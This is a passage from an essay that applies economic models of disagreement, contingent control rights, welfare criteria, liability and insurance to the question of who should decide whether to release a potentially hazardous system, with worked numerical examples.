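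If instead one right decision is enough, the total is higher when each player makes one decision (87.5) than when the developer makes both (87). The difference is small, but the reason for it is general. A player who is already 90% sure that the first decision is right gains little from controlling the second, while the other player still values that control.

When authority over a hazardous system is divided, it makes sense for one body to set both the test plan and the rule for interpreting the results. These are complements, since a good test is wasted if the pass mark is wrong. Two safeguards that can each prevent the same accident are substitutes, so the parties might take one each. The developer might design the system's internal limits while the regulator controls an independent means of shutting it down. Each would then think that at least one of the safeguards was in good hands.

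### Disagreement and effort

Decisions usually have to be carried out by people other than the decision-maker. *The Limits of Authority* (Van den Steen, 2007) gives a reason to delegate that has nothing to do with information. People think their own decisions are better, so they work harder when they are allowed to follow them, provided that effort is worth more when the decision is right. If the burden of effort rises with its square, people work in proportion to how likely they think the plan is to be right. An engineer who is 90% sure of her own plan would then work nine times as hard on it as on the opposite plan.

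Effort is sometimes more useful when the decision is wrong. In *Authority versus Persuasion*, Van den Steen distinguishes effort to carry out a plan from effort to correct it, and expects his results to reverse for corrective effort. He thinks the first kind is more common, which may be true of companies in general. But for a risky release, much of the useful work is corrective, such as looking for faults and checking odd reports from users. Staff who doubt that the system is safe have more reason to do that work well, so a developer confident enough to release a system may be a poor choice to monitor it.

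Delegation also makes coordination harder, because people who disagree will choose different things. If five developers each define "serious incident" differently, nobody can add up their reports. *The Limits of Authority* contrasts this with the case in which an agent chooses differently for private benefit. A firm facing differing priors has to rely more on orders and less on incentives. A larger bonus for success can outweigh a private benefit, but it gives a sincere dissenter more reason to do what he thinks is right. Likewise, the more a developer with a sincere estimate of 0.2% has at stake, the more it would want to make the decision itself.

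Van den Steen also considers a strong culture, meaning one where people think alike, as a way to get both effort and coordination, though it has significant drawbacks. A regulator that hired only from the industry would argue less with developers, but one drawback would be the loss of a second opinion.

### Authority that passes on a warning sign

In the arrangements discussed so far, one party holds each decision permanently, but the parties can also agree that control will change hands if things go badly, as is common in finance. *Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (Vauhkonen, 2003) summarises studies of venture capital in which the investor gets full control of a company if its earnings are low and gives up most of its control if they are very good.

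Landier and Thesmar (2006), in *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, showed that differences in belief alone can produce this arrangement. In their model, half of all projects are good and half are bad. An entrepreneur borrows to start one and later chooses between a growth strategy, which pays only if the project is good, and a safe strategy, which pays the same either way. Before that choice, a good project always generates cash and a bad one only sometimes does, so a project that generates no cash must be bad. A realist who sees no cash will switch to the safe strategy, but an optimist who was certain from the start that the project was good will dismiss the result and carry on.

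Suppose the loan is 50, the safe strategy pays 60, and a bad project generates early cash half the time. A quarter of all projects will then generate no early cash. Under a long-term loan, a realist repays 50 whatever happens. Under a short-term loan, the entrepreneur must repay at the early stage, and if there is no cash, the lender takes over the company and earns 60 from the safe strategy. The lender breaks even if the repayment is about 46.7, because it gets 60 in the quarter of cases with no early cash.

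The optimist chooses the short-term loan because it looks 3.3 cheaper, and the clause that hands over the company seems to cost nothing to someone who is sure it will never apply. The realist knows that both loans cost 50 on average and prefers the long-term one, which carries less risk. The lender doesn't need to find out who is an optimist, since the borrowers reveal this by the loan they choose. The lender also doesn't profit from the optimist's mistake, because competition among lenders keeps its profit at zero.

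Landier and Thesmar tested the prediction on about 39,500 French businesses started or taken over in 1994 or 1998. They compared the growth founders had said they expected with the growth later shown in tax records. Founders who had expected too much relied more on short-term bank credit. At least 12% of founders had overestimated sales growth and at least 24% had underestimated it, so the data suggest that some founders are consistently optimistic, not that founders in general are.

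A founder's forecast can turn out too high because of bad luck as well as optimism, and bad luck may also leave the company needing more short-term credit. To reduce this problem, the two economists used the same founders' forecast errors from three years later as a stand-in for lasting optimism, and the link with short-term credit remained. This is fairly good evidence about small firms and their banks, but much weaker evidence about how a large developer would bargain with a regulator.

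### A trigger for withdrawing a system

The same arrangement could work for a hazardous release. Suppose the law lets the developer release a system but passes authority to the regulator if a specified warning sign appears. Also suppose that the sign always appears in a harmful system in time for someone to withdraw it, that it also appears in one harmless system in a hundred, and that a withdrawn system produces neither benefit nor harm.

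The developer puts the chance of a warning at about 1.2%, so it expects this arrangement to be worth 9.9, compared with 8 for an unconditional release. The regulator puts the chance at about 4% and expects the arrangement to be worth 9.6, compared with a loss of 20 for an unconditional release and zero for refusing. Both sides prefer the arrangement to the other options, and neither has changed its risk estimate.

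For the trigger to work, the warning must usually come in time. The regulator's expected gain shrinks as more of the harmful systems do damage without warning, and it disappears once about a third of them do. For a type of harm that comes without warning, the trigger does not help resolve the dispute.

After a warning, a developer that revises its beliefs in the ordinary way would put the risk at about 17%, and the regulator at about 76%. Both would want to withdraw the system, but who decides still matters if the developer would pay for only part of the harm, or if it is as certain as the optimist in the French study's model. That model's assumption of complete certainty is extreme, but Landier and Thesmar report that the result also holds for moderate optimists if they are optimistic enough and the sign is informative enough.

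A developer may also interpret the warning optimistically. Suppose it thinks that half of all harmless systems would trigger the warning. A warning would then raise its risk estimate only from 0.2% to 0.4%, and it would want to carry on. It would also expect to lose control of the decision half the time, reducing the value of release from 8 to 5. A developer that is sure its system is safe will readily accept a trigger, but one that thinks the trigger measures the wrong thing will fight it. The two sides therefore need to agree on what the warning means before they can use it to settle their remaining disagreement.

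Short-term debt suggests a way to reduce arguments about whether a warning has occurred. A borrower that doesn't pay loses control of the project, so the lender doesn't have to prove that the project is failing. A regulator could likewise grant a licence that lapses after six months unless the developer produces a specified result. A developer that expects to produce the result should have little objection to this.

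### Triggers that are too sensitive

An optimist may give away too much control. In *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), Jakob Infuehr and Volker Laux model loan clauses that give the lender control when earnings fall below a set level. They find that more optimistic entrepreneurs accept a higher level, even though a lower one would make it harder for the lender to close a project they believe in, and that lenders then close some projects that both sides would have thought worth continuing.

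The entrepreneur and the lender attach different probabilities to the bad outcome. Suppose a stricter clause gains the lender 10 in bad conditions and costs the entrepreneur 20. The lender puts the chance of such conditions at 25%, so will reduce the repayment by 2.5 on average in return for the clause. The entrepreneur puts the chance at 5% and thinks the clause costs her only 1. She accepts, although the clause leaves the two of them worse off by 10 in total whenever it applies.

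Lenders often set these clauses tightly and then waive them when borrowers break them, which fits the model. The two economists say that nobody seems to have tested whether more optimistic managers get tighter clauses. They point to a study of 200 biotechnology alliances by Josh Lerner and Robert Merges (1998), in which the financing company received more control if the research was at an early stage, when optimism is most likely. But small companies at an early stage also tend to be short of money, and they may give up control because they have nothing else to offer.

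A developer's consent to a strict trigger is therefore poor evidence for a regulator that the trigger is well designed. A developer in a hurry to launch might accept a trigger that goes off for one harmless system in five, because it doesn't believe its own system will set it off. The public would then lose many useful systems. A power to waive the withdrawal after investigating why the trigger went off would reduce this loss. Infuehr and Laux find a similar role for waivers when the parties may learn something they couldn't have written into the contract.

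### Rewards and penalties for a confident developer

The parties could also leave the decision with the developer and make its income depend on the result. *Overconfidence and Moral Hazard* (de la Rosa, 2007) studies how such contracts work when an agent is more optimistic than the principal and both know it. An agent can be overconfident about the project's basic chance of success, or about how much its effort improves that chance.

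An agent who overestimates how much effort raises the chance of success will work for a smaller bonus. If effort costs the agent 2 and raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, the agent needs a bonus of 10 for success. An agent who thinks effort adds 25 points will work for a bonus of 8. De la Rosa calls this the incentive effect.

The wager effect pushes the bonus up. If the agent gives the project a 90% chance of success and the principal gives it 60%, the agent will trade 9 of its salary for a bonus of 10, leaving aside any dislike of risk. The principal expects that bonus to cost only 6. Both expect to gain from the trade, which is in effect a bet on the project. The incentive effect outweighs the wager effect when the agent is slightly overconfident, and the agent may even gain because it bears less risk, but if the agent is very overconfident, the wager effect is larger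 and the agent takes on far too much risk.

A developer that is willing to accept a severe penalty for an accident may intend to take great care, or may only think it will never have to pay. A developer that believes its monitoring cuts the risk from 3% to 0.2% has a strong reason to keep monitoring, while one that believes the risk is 0.2% whatever it does has almost none. De la Rosa describes the second kind of agent, which overestimates the project's chances of success and underestimates the value of effort, as believing in its own "Midas touch." Both developers would give a regulator the same risk estimate, but the regulator can tell them apart by also asking what the risk would be without the safeguards.

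### Letting the result persuade

Both sides of an open disagreement tend to want a joint test, but Van den Steen shows in *Authority versus Persuasion* that such a test can make it harder for the party in charge to get its orders obeyed.

Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that one of two safety procedures is right, and the developer is 60% sure that the other one is. Following the right procedure is worth 100 to the developer, so it expects to gain 20 by following its own choice instead of the regulator's. A penalty of 30 for disobedience is enough to make it comply. The regulator now commissions a test that identifies the right procedure 80% of the time. The regulator thinks there is a 74% chance that the test will support its view, but the developer thinks the chance is 44%.

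If the result supports the regulator, the developer changes its mind and follows the order willingly. If the result supports the developer, its confidence rises to about 86%, it expects to gain 71 by using its own procedure, and the penalty no longer deters it. The regulator, which was sure enough of its own view to discount the result, has then lost the compliance it had before the test. A regulator with strong powers therefore risks losing compliance when it tries to persuade. A regulator whose penalties were already too weak has less to lose, and a small penalty that the developer would otherwise have ignored may be enough once a test has half convinced it.

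Another option is to let one side try its preferred procedure. It matters who carries out the trial, because people tend to put more effort into a procedure they believe in. Suppose a good procedure works 80% of the time when people apply it fully and 30% of the time when they don't, while a bad one works 10% of the time in either case. The developer is 90% sure that its procedure is good. If its own staff apply the procedure fully and it fails, the developer's confidence drops to 67%. If reluctant staff apply it and it fails, the developer's confidence drops only to 87.5%, because it can reasonably blame their lack of effort.

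A successful trial is also more convincing to a doubter when the people running it believe in the procedure. Someone who gave the procedure a 40% chance of being good would move to 84% after a success if the effort was wholehearted, but only to 67% if it was half-hearted. A regulator that expects the developer's procedure to fail may therefore do better to let the developer try it than to forbid it. If the regulator imposes its own procedure on unwilling staff, neither side will learn much from a failure.

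Settling the disagreement with a trial works only if everyone can tolerate the failure. In the running example, the failure that would prove the regulator right means a loss of 1,000, and a single release without an accident would change few minds. Trials are more useful for the smaller questions behind the dispute, such as whether the monitoring team catches deliberately planted faults, because those results come quickly and a bad one does little damage.

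## Whose probabilities should count when outsiders bear the harm?

A deal can benefit everyone who signs it, by their own estimates, and still be bad for outsiders. Suppose that releasing a system would gain the developer 10 but lose the company hosting it 11. Together they would lose 1, so they would normally have no reason to go ahead. But the developer puts the risk of harm at 0.2% and the host puts it at 3%, and this disagreement makes a deal possible. The developer pays the host 6 now and promises another 200 if the harm occurs. The developer then expects to gain 10 − 6 − 0.4 = 3.6, and the host expects to gain 6 + 6 − 11 = 1. Both sign, although neither has counted the loss of 1,000 that the harm would cause to other people.

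The deal is worth 4.6 by Van den Steen's measure of welfare, which adds up what each party expects by its own estimate of the risk. If both parties used the same estimate, whatever it was, they would lose 1 between them. Counting the outsiders' losses makes the deal look worse still, but someone must choose which estimate to use for them. Their expected loss is 2 by the developer's estimate and 30 by the host's.

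### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued against this principle in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), a paper he wrote in 1997. He focused on cases where people agree for conflicting reasons, which he called spurious unanimity.

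Mongin imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour, paid for entirely by an outside organisation. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and techniques to sweep away a way of life they think backward. The rest love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Mongin argues that this unanimous support gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge.

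He argues that an observer who ranks options on society's behalf needs reasons, and that a bare preference is not a reason. If the observer may use only the citizens' own preferences and reasons, the ranking must rest on their reasons, which conflict here. The citizens may all be rational, and the bridge may still be a good idea, but the vote does not settle whether it is.

In the general case, one person thinks an uncertain event is more likely than not and prefers the first of two outcomes, while another thinks the event is less likely than not and prefers the second. Both will prefer a plan that delivers the first outcome if the event happens, and the second if it doesn't, to the reverse plan. Mongin shows that such cases are common. In the standard theory of rational choice, there are infinitely many of them whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes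 differently. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

Respecting agreements that people reach for different reasons also leads to a contradiction. Suppose the observer must follow the same rules of rational choice as the individuals and honour all their unanimous preferences. If the individuals differ in both probabilities and tastes, the observer can do this, if at all, only by adopting one person's probabilities or one person's tastes entirely. The contradiction disappears if the observer honours only agreements that rest on shared reasons.

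Even agreement about probabilities may not be binding. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, from which two people each draw a ball in private and then put it back. If 90% of the balls are black, someone who drew white will think it 90% likely that the two balls differ in colour. If both people say this is likely, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the balls are the same colour. A regulator could make a similar mistake by accepting a low risk estimate shared by a developer and an outside tester, if each had found a different fault, harmless alone but dangerous in combination. The regulator would need to see the evidence as well as the two estimates.

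### Deals that a shared belief could justify

One reply to Mongin is that probabilities are personal, like tastes, so a trade based on different beliefs is as good as any other. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, answer by comparing two trades described by identical equations. In one, Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann and Bill bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, because she puts the chance at two-thirds and he puts it at one-third. The trades differ because Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil, while nobody has grounds to talk Alice out of liking apples.

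Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition to the Pareto principle. Their no-betting criterion endorses a change only if

- everyone affected by the change prefers it, by their own beliefs; and
- there is at least one probability that, if all of them held it, would still lead all of them to prefer it.

The oil bet fails the second condition because, at any shared probability, one side's expected gain is the other's expected loss. An investor's stake in a start-up can pass, even if the founder puts the chance of success at 90% and the investor at 30%, because the founder is sharing a risk she could not bear alone. The deal between the developer and the host fails because, at any shared estimate, they have a combined expected loss of 1.

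"Everyone affected" includes outsiders. In the running example, the people who may suffer the harm and gain nothing will not prefer a plain release, and the developer will not prefer a ban, so the criterion endorses neither. Gilboa and colleagues meant it to be cautious, and it never ranks two options that the ordinary Pareto principle leaves unranked. They also say that some decisions, such as whether to use nuclear power or wage a war, must be made for everyone as a group. Releasing a hazardous system looks like one of these.

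Compensation can make the criterion apply again. Suppose the developer promises the outsiders 1,100 if the harm occurs, that it can pay, and that money makes up for the harm. The developer expects to gain 10 − 2.2 = 7.8. The outsiders, who share the regulator's estimate of 3%, expect to gain 3. Both would also gain if everyone believed 0.2%, so the deal meets the criterion, although at 3% its expected overall loss is 20. The developer would bear that loss, and the outsiders would still gain. The remaining dispute is about the developer's own money, where its estimate has a much stronger claim to count.

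The second condition has a loophole. Gilboa and colleagues allow any shared probability, including one that nobody holds, because if some people are wrong, all of them might be. But they point out that the test then depends on which outcomes are included. If one of them is that the deal brings everyone eternal bliss, a shared belief in that outcome will justify almost anything. A developer defending a contract this way could point to a future in which its system cures every disease. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, also argue that the criterion may be too narrow for people who cannot settle on a single probability, which may well describe many regulators.

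### Judging release by every estimate in between

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet about a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure that it isn't. They must cut the pillow open to find out. The loser will pay the winner $100, and the winner will replace the pillow for $50. Each expects to make $35. An observer who has no idea what is in the pillow can still say that the bet is wasteful, because it moves $100 from one man to the other and destroys a pillow whoever is right.

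Their belief-neutral criterion generalises this. The observer treats every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable, including each party's own. One option is belief-neutral superior to another if its expected social welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief and strictly higher under at least one. A second version doesn't require choosing how to add up different people's welfare. In this version, an arrangement is inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would help someone and hurt nobody. The alternative may differ from one belief to the next.

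In the running example, reasonable beliefs range from 0.2% to 3%. If the developer's estimate gets a weight *w* and the regulator's gets the rest, release is worthwhile when 0.2*w* + 3(1 − *w*) < 1, so *w* must be above about 71%. Release is better at some permitted weights and blocking is better at others, so the criterion does not rank the two options. The developer had to bear the same 71% share of the consequences to win control in a bargain, because a bargain in effect weights each party's estimate by its stake.

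Brunnermeier and colleagues give a similar case, in which Bob thinks the pillow is poisonous and removing it would bring a benefit of $100. The bet loses $35 under Joe's belief and gains $85 under Bob's. When no option is efficient or inefficient under every reasonable belief, they advise against intervening in the market. That may be sensible for traders risking their own money, but for a hazardous release it would leave the decision to the developer by default. If a law required approval before release, the default would be to block it instead. The criterion gives no reason to prefer one default to the other.

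It can still find a third option that is better than both. The staged release described earlier stops a harmful system after a tenth of the harm. Using the developer's estimate, it is worth about 9.8, compared with 8 for full release. Using the regulator's, it is worth about 6.7, compared with zero for blocking. Staged release is better than full release or blocking however the two estimates are weighted, so nobody has to decide whose probabilities count.

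This result depends on which beliefs count as reasonable. The staged release stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 9.2%, so one participant with an estimate of 10% could prevent the criterion from ranking it above blocking. Brunnermeier and colleagues let the observer widen the set of beliefs or remove those known to be wrong, but whoever has that power already has much of the authority. They also designed the criterion for people who process evidence badly, and set aside honest differences in priors. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) addresses the related question of which belief a planner should choose when she fears that individuals' beliefs are distorted.

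I expect outsiders would object most to how the three economists define harm to others, which they judge by the beliefs of the person who causes it. This makes the test stricter in the pillow bet, because each man thinks he is taking the other's money. It makes the test looser for an optimistic developer, who thinks it is imposing an expected harm of only 2. One of the three economists disagrees with using the word "externality" this broadly.

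### Weights that follow the risk

Gollier (2007), in *Whom should we believe?*, derives how much weight each member's beliefs should get when a group disagrees about a risk. He assumes the members can share risks efficiently, so that those who mind a loss least take on more of it. He proves that the group should then act on a probability that gives more weight to the beliefs of its more risk-tolerant members, because they carry more of the risk.

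The group's probability is an average of its members' probabilities, weighted by wealth, in the simple case where each person's tolerance for risk is proportional to their wealth. If the developer had three-quarters of the wealth and the public had the rest, the average of 0.2% and 3% would be 0.9%, just under the release threshold. With the shares reversed, it would be 2.3%. Gollier also finds that more disagreement about an outcome raises the probability the group attaches to it. If two equally wealthy people both start at 0.77% and move apart by equal proportions, to 0.2% and 3%, their average roughly doubles to 1.6%.

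Gollier's result depends on efficient risk sharing. A developer that keeps the benefit and pays for 100 of a harm of 1,000 is not sharing the risk efficiently, because outsiders carry the other 900 however well they tolerate risk. If the weights followed the losses each party would bear, the developer's estimate would get 10% and the outsiders' 90%, for a weighted average of about 2.7%. This goes beyond what Gollier proved, but it keeps his link between bearing a risk and influencing the estimate of its probability.

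### The citizens of Happyville

These calculations used the regulator's risk estimate for the outsiders, but the outsiders may estimate the risk differently. The economist Paul Portney posed this problem in 1992 with an imaginary town called Happyville. In the version in *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009), the citizens wrongly believe that their drinking water is contaminated, and a well-meaning director must decide whether to pay for a clean-up.

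A populist director maximises welfare according to the citizens' beliefs, while a paternalistic one uses his own. If citizens are afraid of tap water that is in fact safe, a populist might clean it anyway. Salanié and Treich show that even a paternalist might do so, because he has to allow for how citizens respond to regulation. If the citizens would otherwise spend 8 on bottled water, a clean-up that costs 5 and reassures them saves 3.

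A paternalist can even regulate more than a populist while believing the danger is smaller. Suppose the harm in the running example falls on the system's users, who put the risk at 3%, while the regulator puts it at 0.2%. A tax-funded safeguard would cost 6 and prevent five accidents in six. Users stay away without it, because they expect a harm of 30 for a benefit of 10. The safeguard lowers the harm they expect to 5, so they use the system. A populist rejects the safeguard because it brings a net loss of 1 by the users' estimate (10 − 5 − 6). A paternalist requires it because it brings a net gain of about 3.7 by the regulator's.

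If people cannot stay away, the order reverses. The safeguard then reduces expected harm by 25 under the users' estimate and by about 1.7 under the regulator's, so the populist buys it and the paternalist doesn't. Outsiders usually cannot stay away, because declining to use the product does not protect them from an accident. A paternalist who is less worried than outsiders are will give them less protection than they want.

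The case for using the public's estimate is partly democratic. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes Dudley and Mannix, who say that an honest analysis reports what consumers think, not what a regulator thinks they should think. They compare overriding consumers to changing an election result because the voters were biased. But they are discussing what people buy for themselves. When one group's beliefs determine what another group may do, somebody has to ask whether those beliefs are true.

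The distinction between apples and oil prices suggests a compromise. The public could set the release threshold by deciding how bad a harm is and what benefit would justify risking it, which are matters of value, and the regulator could estimate how likely the harm is. This works only if the regulator's estimate is better than the public's, and a regulator's confidence in its own staff doesn't establish that.

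### The argument for public authority

The usual argument for giving a public body the final decision depends on three claims, each open to challenge: the harm would fall on outsiders, they have not consented to it, and a public body represents them.

Harm to outsiders matters because of a principle that most opponents of regulation also accept. A part of *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* opens with John Stuart Mill's statement that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Blocking the release of a dangerous system clearly meets that condition. But blocking a release can also hurt outsiders. If the system would have found a treatment for a disease, the patients who go without it did not choose that either. The argument still holds, but a body acting for outsiders must count what they would gain from release as well as what they might lose.

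Consent from the people at risk is hard to obtain, even though they could in principle negotiate with the developer and accept payment for the danger. Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, note that victims of pollution cannot bargain in this way when organising them is too costly. Critics can reply that nobody asks every pedestrian to consent to traffic, and that requiring unanimous consent would stop almost everything. That is a good reason not to give each outsider a veto, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide for them, since a community can accept the risk of traffic through laws it can change.

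The claim that a public body represents the outsiders is the weakest of the three. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, describes critics who think officials often know too little to be trusted. Viscusi and Gayer add that government policies are subject to the same irrationalities that officials cite to justify intervening. Officials may also expect more blame for an accident than for a useful product that never appeared, which gives them a reason to overstate the risk. If a regulator counted only a tenth of the benefit, its threshold would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and it would block the release even if it accepted the developer's estimate of 0.2%.

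Industry may also capture a regulator, so that it serves the companies it oversees. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* models this case and finds that activists can raise social welfare by disciplining the regulator, even though they know less than it does and their actions are costly. Outsiders might therefore want both a regulator to act for them and a right to challenge approvals, in court or elsewhere.

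A captured regulator may still be a better judge than the developer. Suppose it counts all of the 100 in harm that the developer would bear but only half of the 900 that outsiders would bear. It would allow release at any risk below about 1.8%, which is too lenient, but the developer would allow release at any risk below 10%. A regulator that ignores foreigners makes a similar mistake. If half of the harm would fall on people abroad, its threshold rises from 1% to 2%, and those people have no vote to correct it.

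## Can liability and insurance settle the disagreement?

If outsiders have reason to distrust both the developer and the regulator, the law can make the developer liable, meaning it must compensate victims for any harm it causes. The developer still decides whether to release the system, but it has to consider the expected cost of liability, which is the probability of harm multiplied by what it would have to pay. Because it calculates this cost using its own risk estimate, the developer in the running example expects to pay only 2 and releases the system.

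Insurance introduces the insurer's estimate of the risk. An insurer that puts the risk at 3% has to charge at least 30 for full cover. The developer thinks the cover is worth only 2, so it declines if cover is voluntary. If the law makes full cover compulsory, the developer must pay at least 30 for a release that brings it 10, so it doesn't release. Whatever its own estimate, it releases only if the premium is below 10, which requires the insurer to put the risk below the release threshold of 1%. The insurer therefore in effect holds the deployment authority.

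The insurer can apply this test without knowing what the release is worth. A developer whose system would bring a benefit of 40 could pay the 30 and release it, which is the right decision if the insurer's estimate is correct. The insurer also loses money if it sets the premium too low, whereas an official who approves a dangerous product usually doesn't.

### Which insurer decides

Developers can shop around for cover. Suppose five insurers put the risk at 0.8%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 6%. The developer buys from the insurer with the lowest estimate, and the release goes ahead even though the other four would have charged too much to make it worthwhile. When insurers compete, the most optimistic one therefore tends to decide whether a system is released, and it may know more than the others or may have made the biggest mistake.

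When harm is rare, insurers are slow to discover such mistakes. An insurer that charged 2 per release when the true risk was 3% would still have a 74% chance of no claims in ten releases.

The insurer must also be able to pay. An insurer with assets of 200 can't lose more than 200, so at a 3% risk it could charge 6 for a policy that promises 1,000. The developer would buy the policy and release the system. A law that makes insurance compulsory therefore has to set capital requirements for insurers too.

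A liability policy pays only what the developer legally owes. If victims could prove only a third of the harm in court, an insurer that put the risk at 3% would charge about 10 for full cover, and the developer would break even by releasing. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) criticise the draft for suggesting that insurance without liability would make companies bear the costs they cause. The comments appear on the Institute for Law & AI's website but give only their writers' own views.

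### Harm larger than the developer can pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this distorts the company's decisions. If the harm would exceed the company's assets *y*, the company loses only *y*. A company that cares only about its average result therefore goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds the cost of its precautions plus *p* × *y*, where *p* is the probability of the harm. For society, the decision should use the whole loss *L* in place of *y*. This is why the developer described earlier, with only 100 to lose, releases at any risk below 10%.

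Compulsory cover limited to 100 leaves the same gap. An insurer that estimates the risk at 3% charges 3 for the cover, and the developer pays it and releases the system. The insurer has no financial reason to consider the other 900, so the policy limit matters as much as the insurer's risk estimate.

| Arrangement | Whose estimate sets the cost | Expected cost to the developer | Release stops when that estimate reaches |
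|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, developer can pay 1,000 | Developer's | 2 | 1% |
| Liability, developer can pay 100 | Developer's | 0.2 | 10% |
| Compulsory cover of 100 | Insurer's | 3 | About 10% |
| Compulsory cover of 300 | Insurer's | 9 | About 3.3% |
| Compulsory cover of 1,000 | Insurer's | 30 | 1% |

The rows for partial cover leave out the small amount the developer expects to lose from its own assets. If the insurer's estimate is 3%, a legislature in effect allows the release by requiring cover of 300 and blocks it by requiring 400.

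A developer with 100 in assets wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily even if it agreed with the insurer about the risk, because 27 of the 30 it paid in premium would cover harm that it would otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell proved that a company in this position buys no cover if it cares only about its average result. If it dislikes risk and the insurer can observe its precautions, it buys full cover if its assets are above a critical level and none if they are below it. A refusal to insure therefore doesn't show that a developer thinks its system is safe.

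One response to the missing 900 is to increase the penalties for smaller accidents. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that if an AI accident killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent even greater harm. The article recommends punitive damages, which are awards larger than the victim's loss.

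Punitive damages can deter a company only if it can pay them. Suppose a developer could pay only 100 of a major harm of 1,000, and the faults that might cause that harm are ten times as likely to cause a minor accident with a loss of 10. If the risk of the major harm is 3%, the risk of the minor accident is 30%, so an extra penalty of 90 for the minor accident would add 27 to the developer's expected cost. This equals 3% of the 900 it couldn't pay for the major harm. The developer could pay the 100 it would owe in total for the minor accident. But if it sincerely put the risk of the major harm at 0.2%, it would expect the extra penalty to cost only 1.8 and would still release the system.

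### When the insurer can't see the precautions

Compulsory insurance can also change how much care a developer takes. Suppose everyone agrees that a safeguard costing 2.8 would cut the risk from 3% to 0.5%. The safeguard would reduce expected harm by 25 and give the release a net benefit to society of 2.2. But an uninsured developer with 100 to lose wouldn't install it, because it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only 2.5.

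If full cover is compulsory and the insurer can verify the safeguard, installing it cuts the premium from 30 to 5, so the developer installs it and releases the system. If the insurer can't verify the safeguard, installing it doesn't lower the premium, so the developer has no reason to pay for it. The insurer expects this and charges 30, and the developer doesn't release a system that could have been worth releasing.

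Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. Once insured, it may cut back on inspections and staff training if these don't affect its premium or its cover. Insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour. This suggests they could price a developer's built-in safety limits more accurately than its attention to odd reports from users.

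Shavell also compared strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, with a negligence rule, under which it pays only if it failed to take due care. The negligence rule gives a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to be careful. If courts treated the safeguard as due care, the uninsured developer would install it, because spending 2.8 would eliminate its whole expected liability of 3.

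The weakness of the negligence rule is that a careful company pays nothing for the harm that remains. If the safeguard cut the risk only to 2%, the developer would still install it and release the system, but it would not have to pay for the remaining expected harm of 20.

### Assets or insurance

The law could instead require developers to own enough to pay for any harm. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (Shavell, 2005) points out that financial requirements may improve companies' decisions but also keep some companies with few assets out of activities they should be able to do. Shavell's 1986 paper describes a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only $100,000. A company that could easily pay $100,000 should be able to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million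 in assets might stop it from doing so.

These models assume that everyone agrees on the probability of harm. If the parties' estimates differ, an asset requirement leaves the decision with the developer and gives it a financial reason to act on its own estimate, as would a bond or a licence structured as a bet. Compulsory insurance gives the decision to the insurer, whose estimate replaces the developer's. A legislature that thinks developers are honest but too optimistic therefore needs to require insurance.

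### When safe and overconfident developers look alike

Insurers may be unable to tell a safe developer from one that wrongly thinks it is safe. *Overconfidence, Insurance and Paternalism* (Sandroni and Squintani, 2007) studies how this affects the case for compulsory insurance. It starts from a standard model in which insurers can't distinguish high-risk buyers from low-risk ones.

If insurers in this model offered full cover at the low-risk price, high-risk buyers would take it too and the insurers would lose money. So they sell low-risk buyers a cheap policy with too little cover to attract high-risk buyers. A compulsory basic policy can make both groups better off. It gives high-risk buyers some cover at a lower price, which makes them less tempted by the cheap policy, so insurers can sell low-risk buyers more cover. If there are few enough high-risk buyers, the extra cover is worth more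 to low-risk buyers than the subsidy they pay through the basic policy.

Sandroni and Squintani added overconfident buyers, who have a high risk but think it is low. They choose the same policy as low-risk buyers, and their claims push up its price. If there are enough of them, the policy becomes too expensive to attract people who know their risk is high. Compulsory cover then has no benefit for low-risk buyers and only makes them subsidise everyone else. If there are even more overconfident buyers, the price rises so much that neither overconfident nor low-risk buyers insure voluntarily.

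A similar problem could arise among developers. Suppose half of those that estimate their risk at 0.2% are right, and the other half have a risk of 3%. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it uses the average of 1.6% and charges 16 for full cover, so none of them release. Each safe developer's release would have produced a net gain of 8. The premium exceeds 10 when more than about 29% of these developers are mistaken.

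Sandroni and Squintani say that their analysis doesn't apply to liability insurance. Buyers in their model insure against their own losses, so making low-risk buyers worse off is a serious objection, whereas liability insurance protects other people. If the insurer can't separate the two kinds of developer, society would lose an average of 6 per release by letting them all release, so blocking them all would be better.

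Better information would help more than lower premiums. In the Sandroni and Squintani model, drivers who think they are safe join a voluntary training course to get cheaper insurance, and some learn that they were wrong. An insurer could likewise offer a discount to developers that submit to an audit, and a confident developer should accept because it expects to pass.

### What insurers charge when experts disagree

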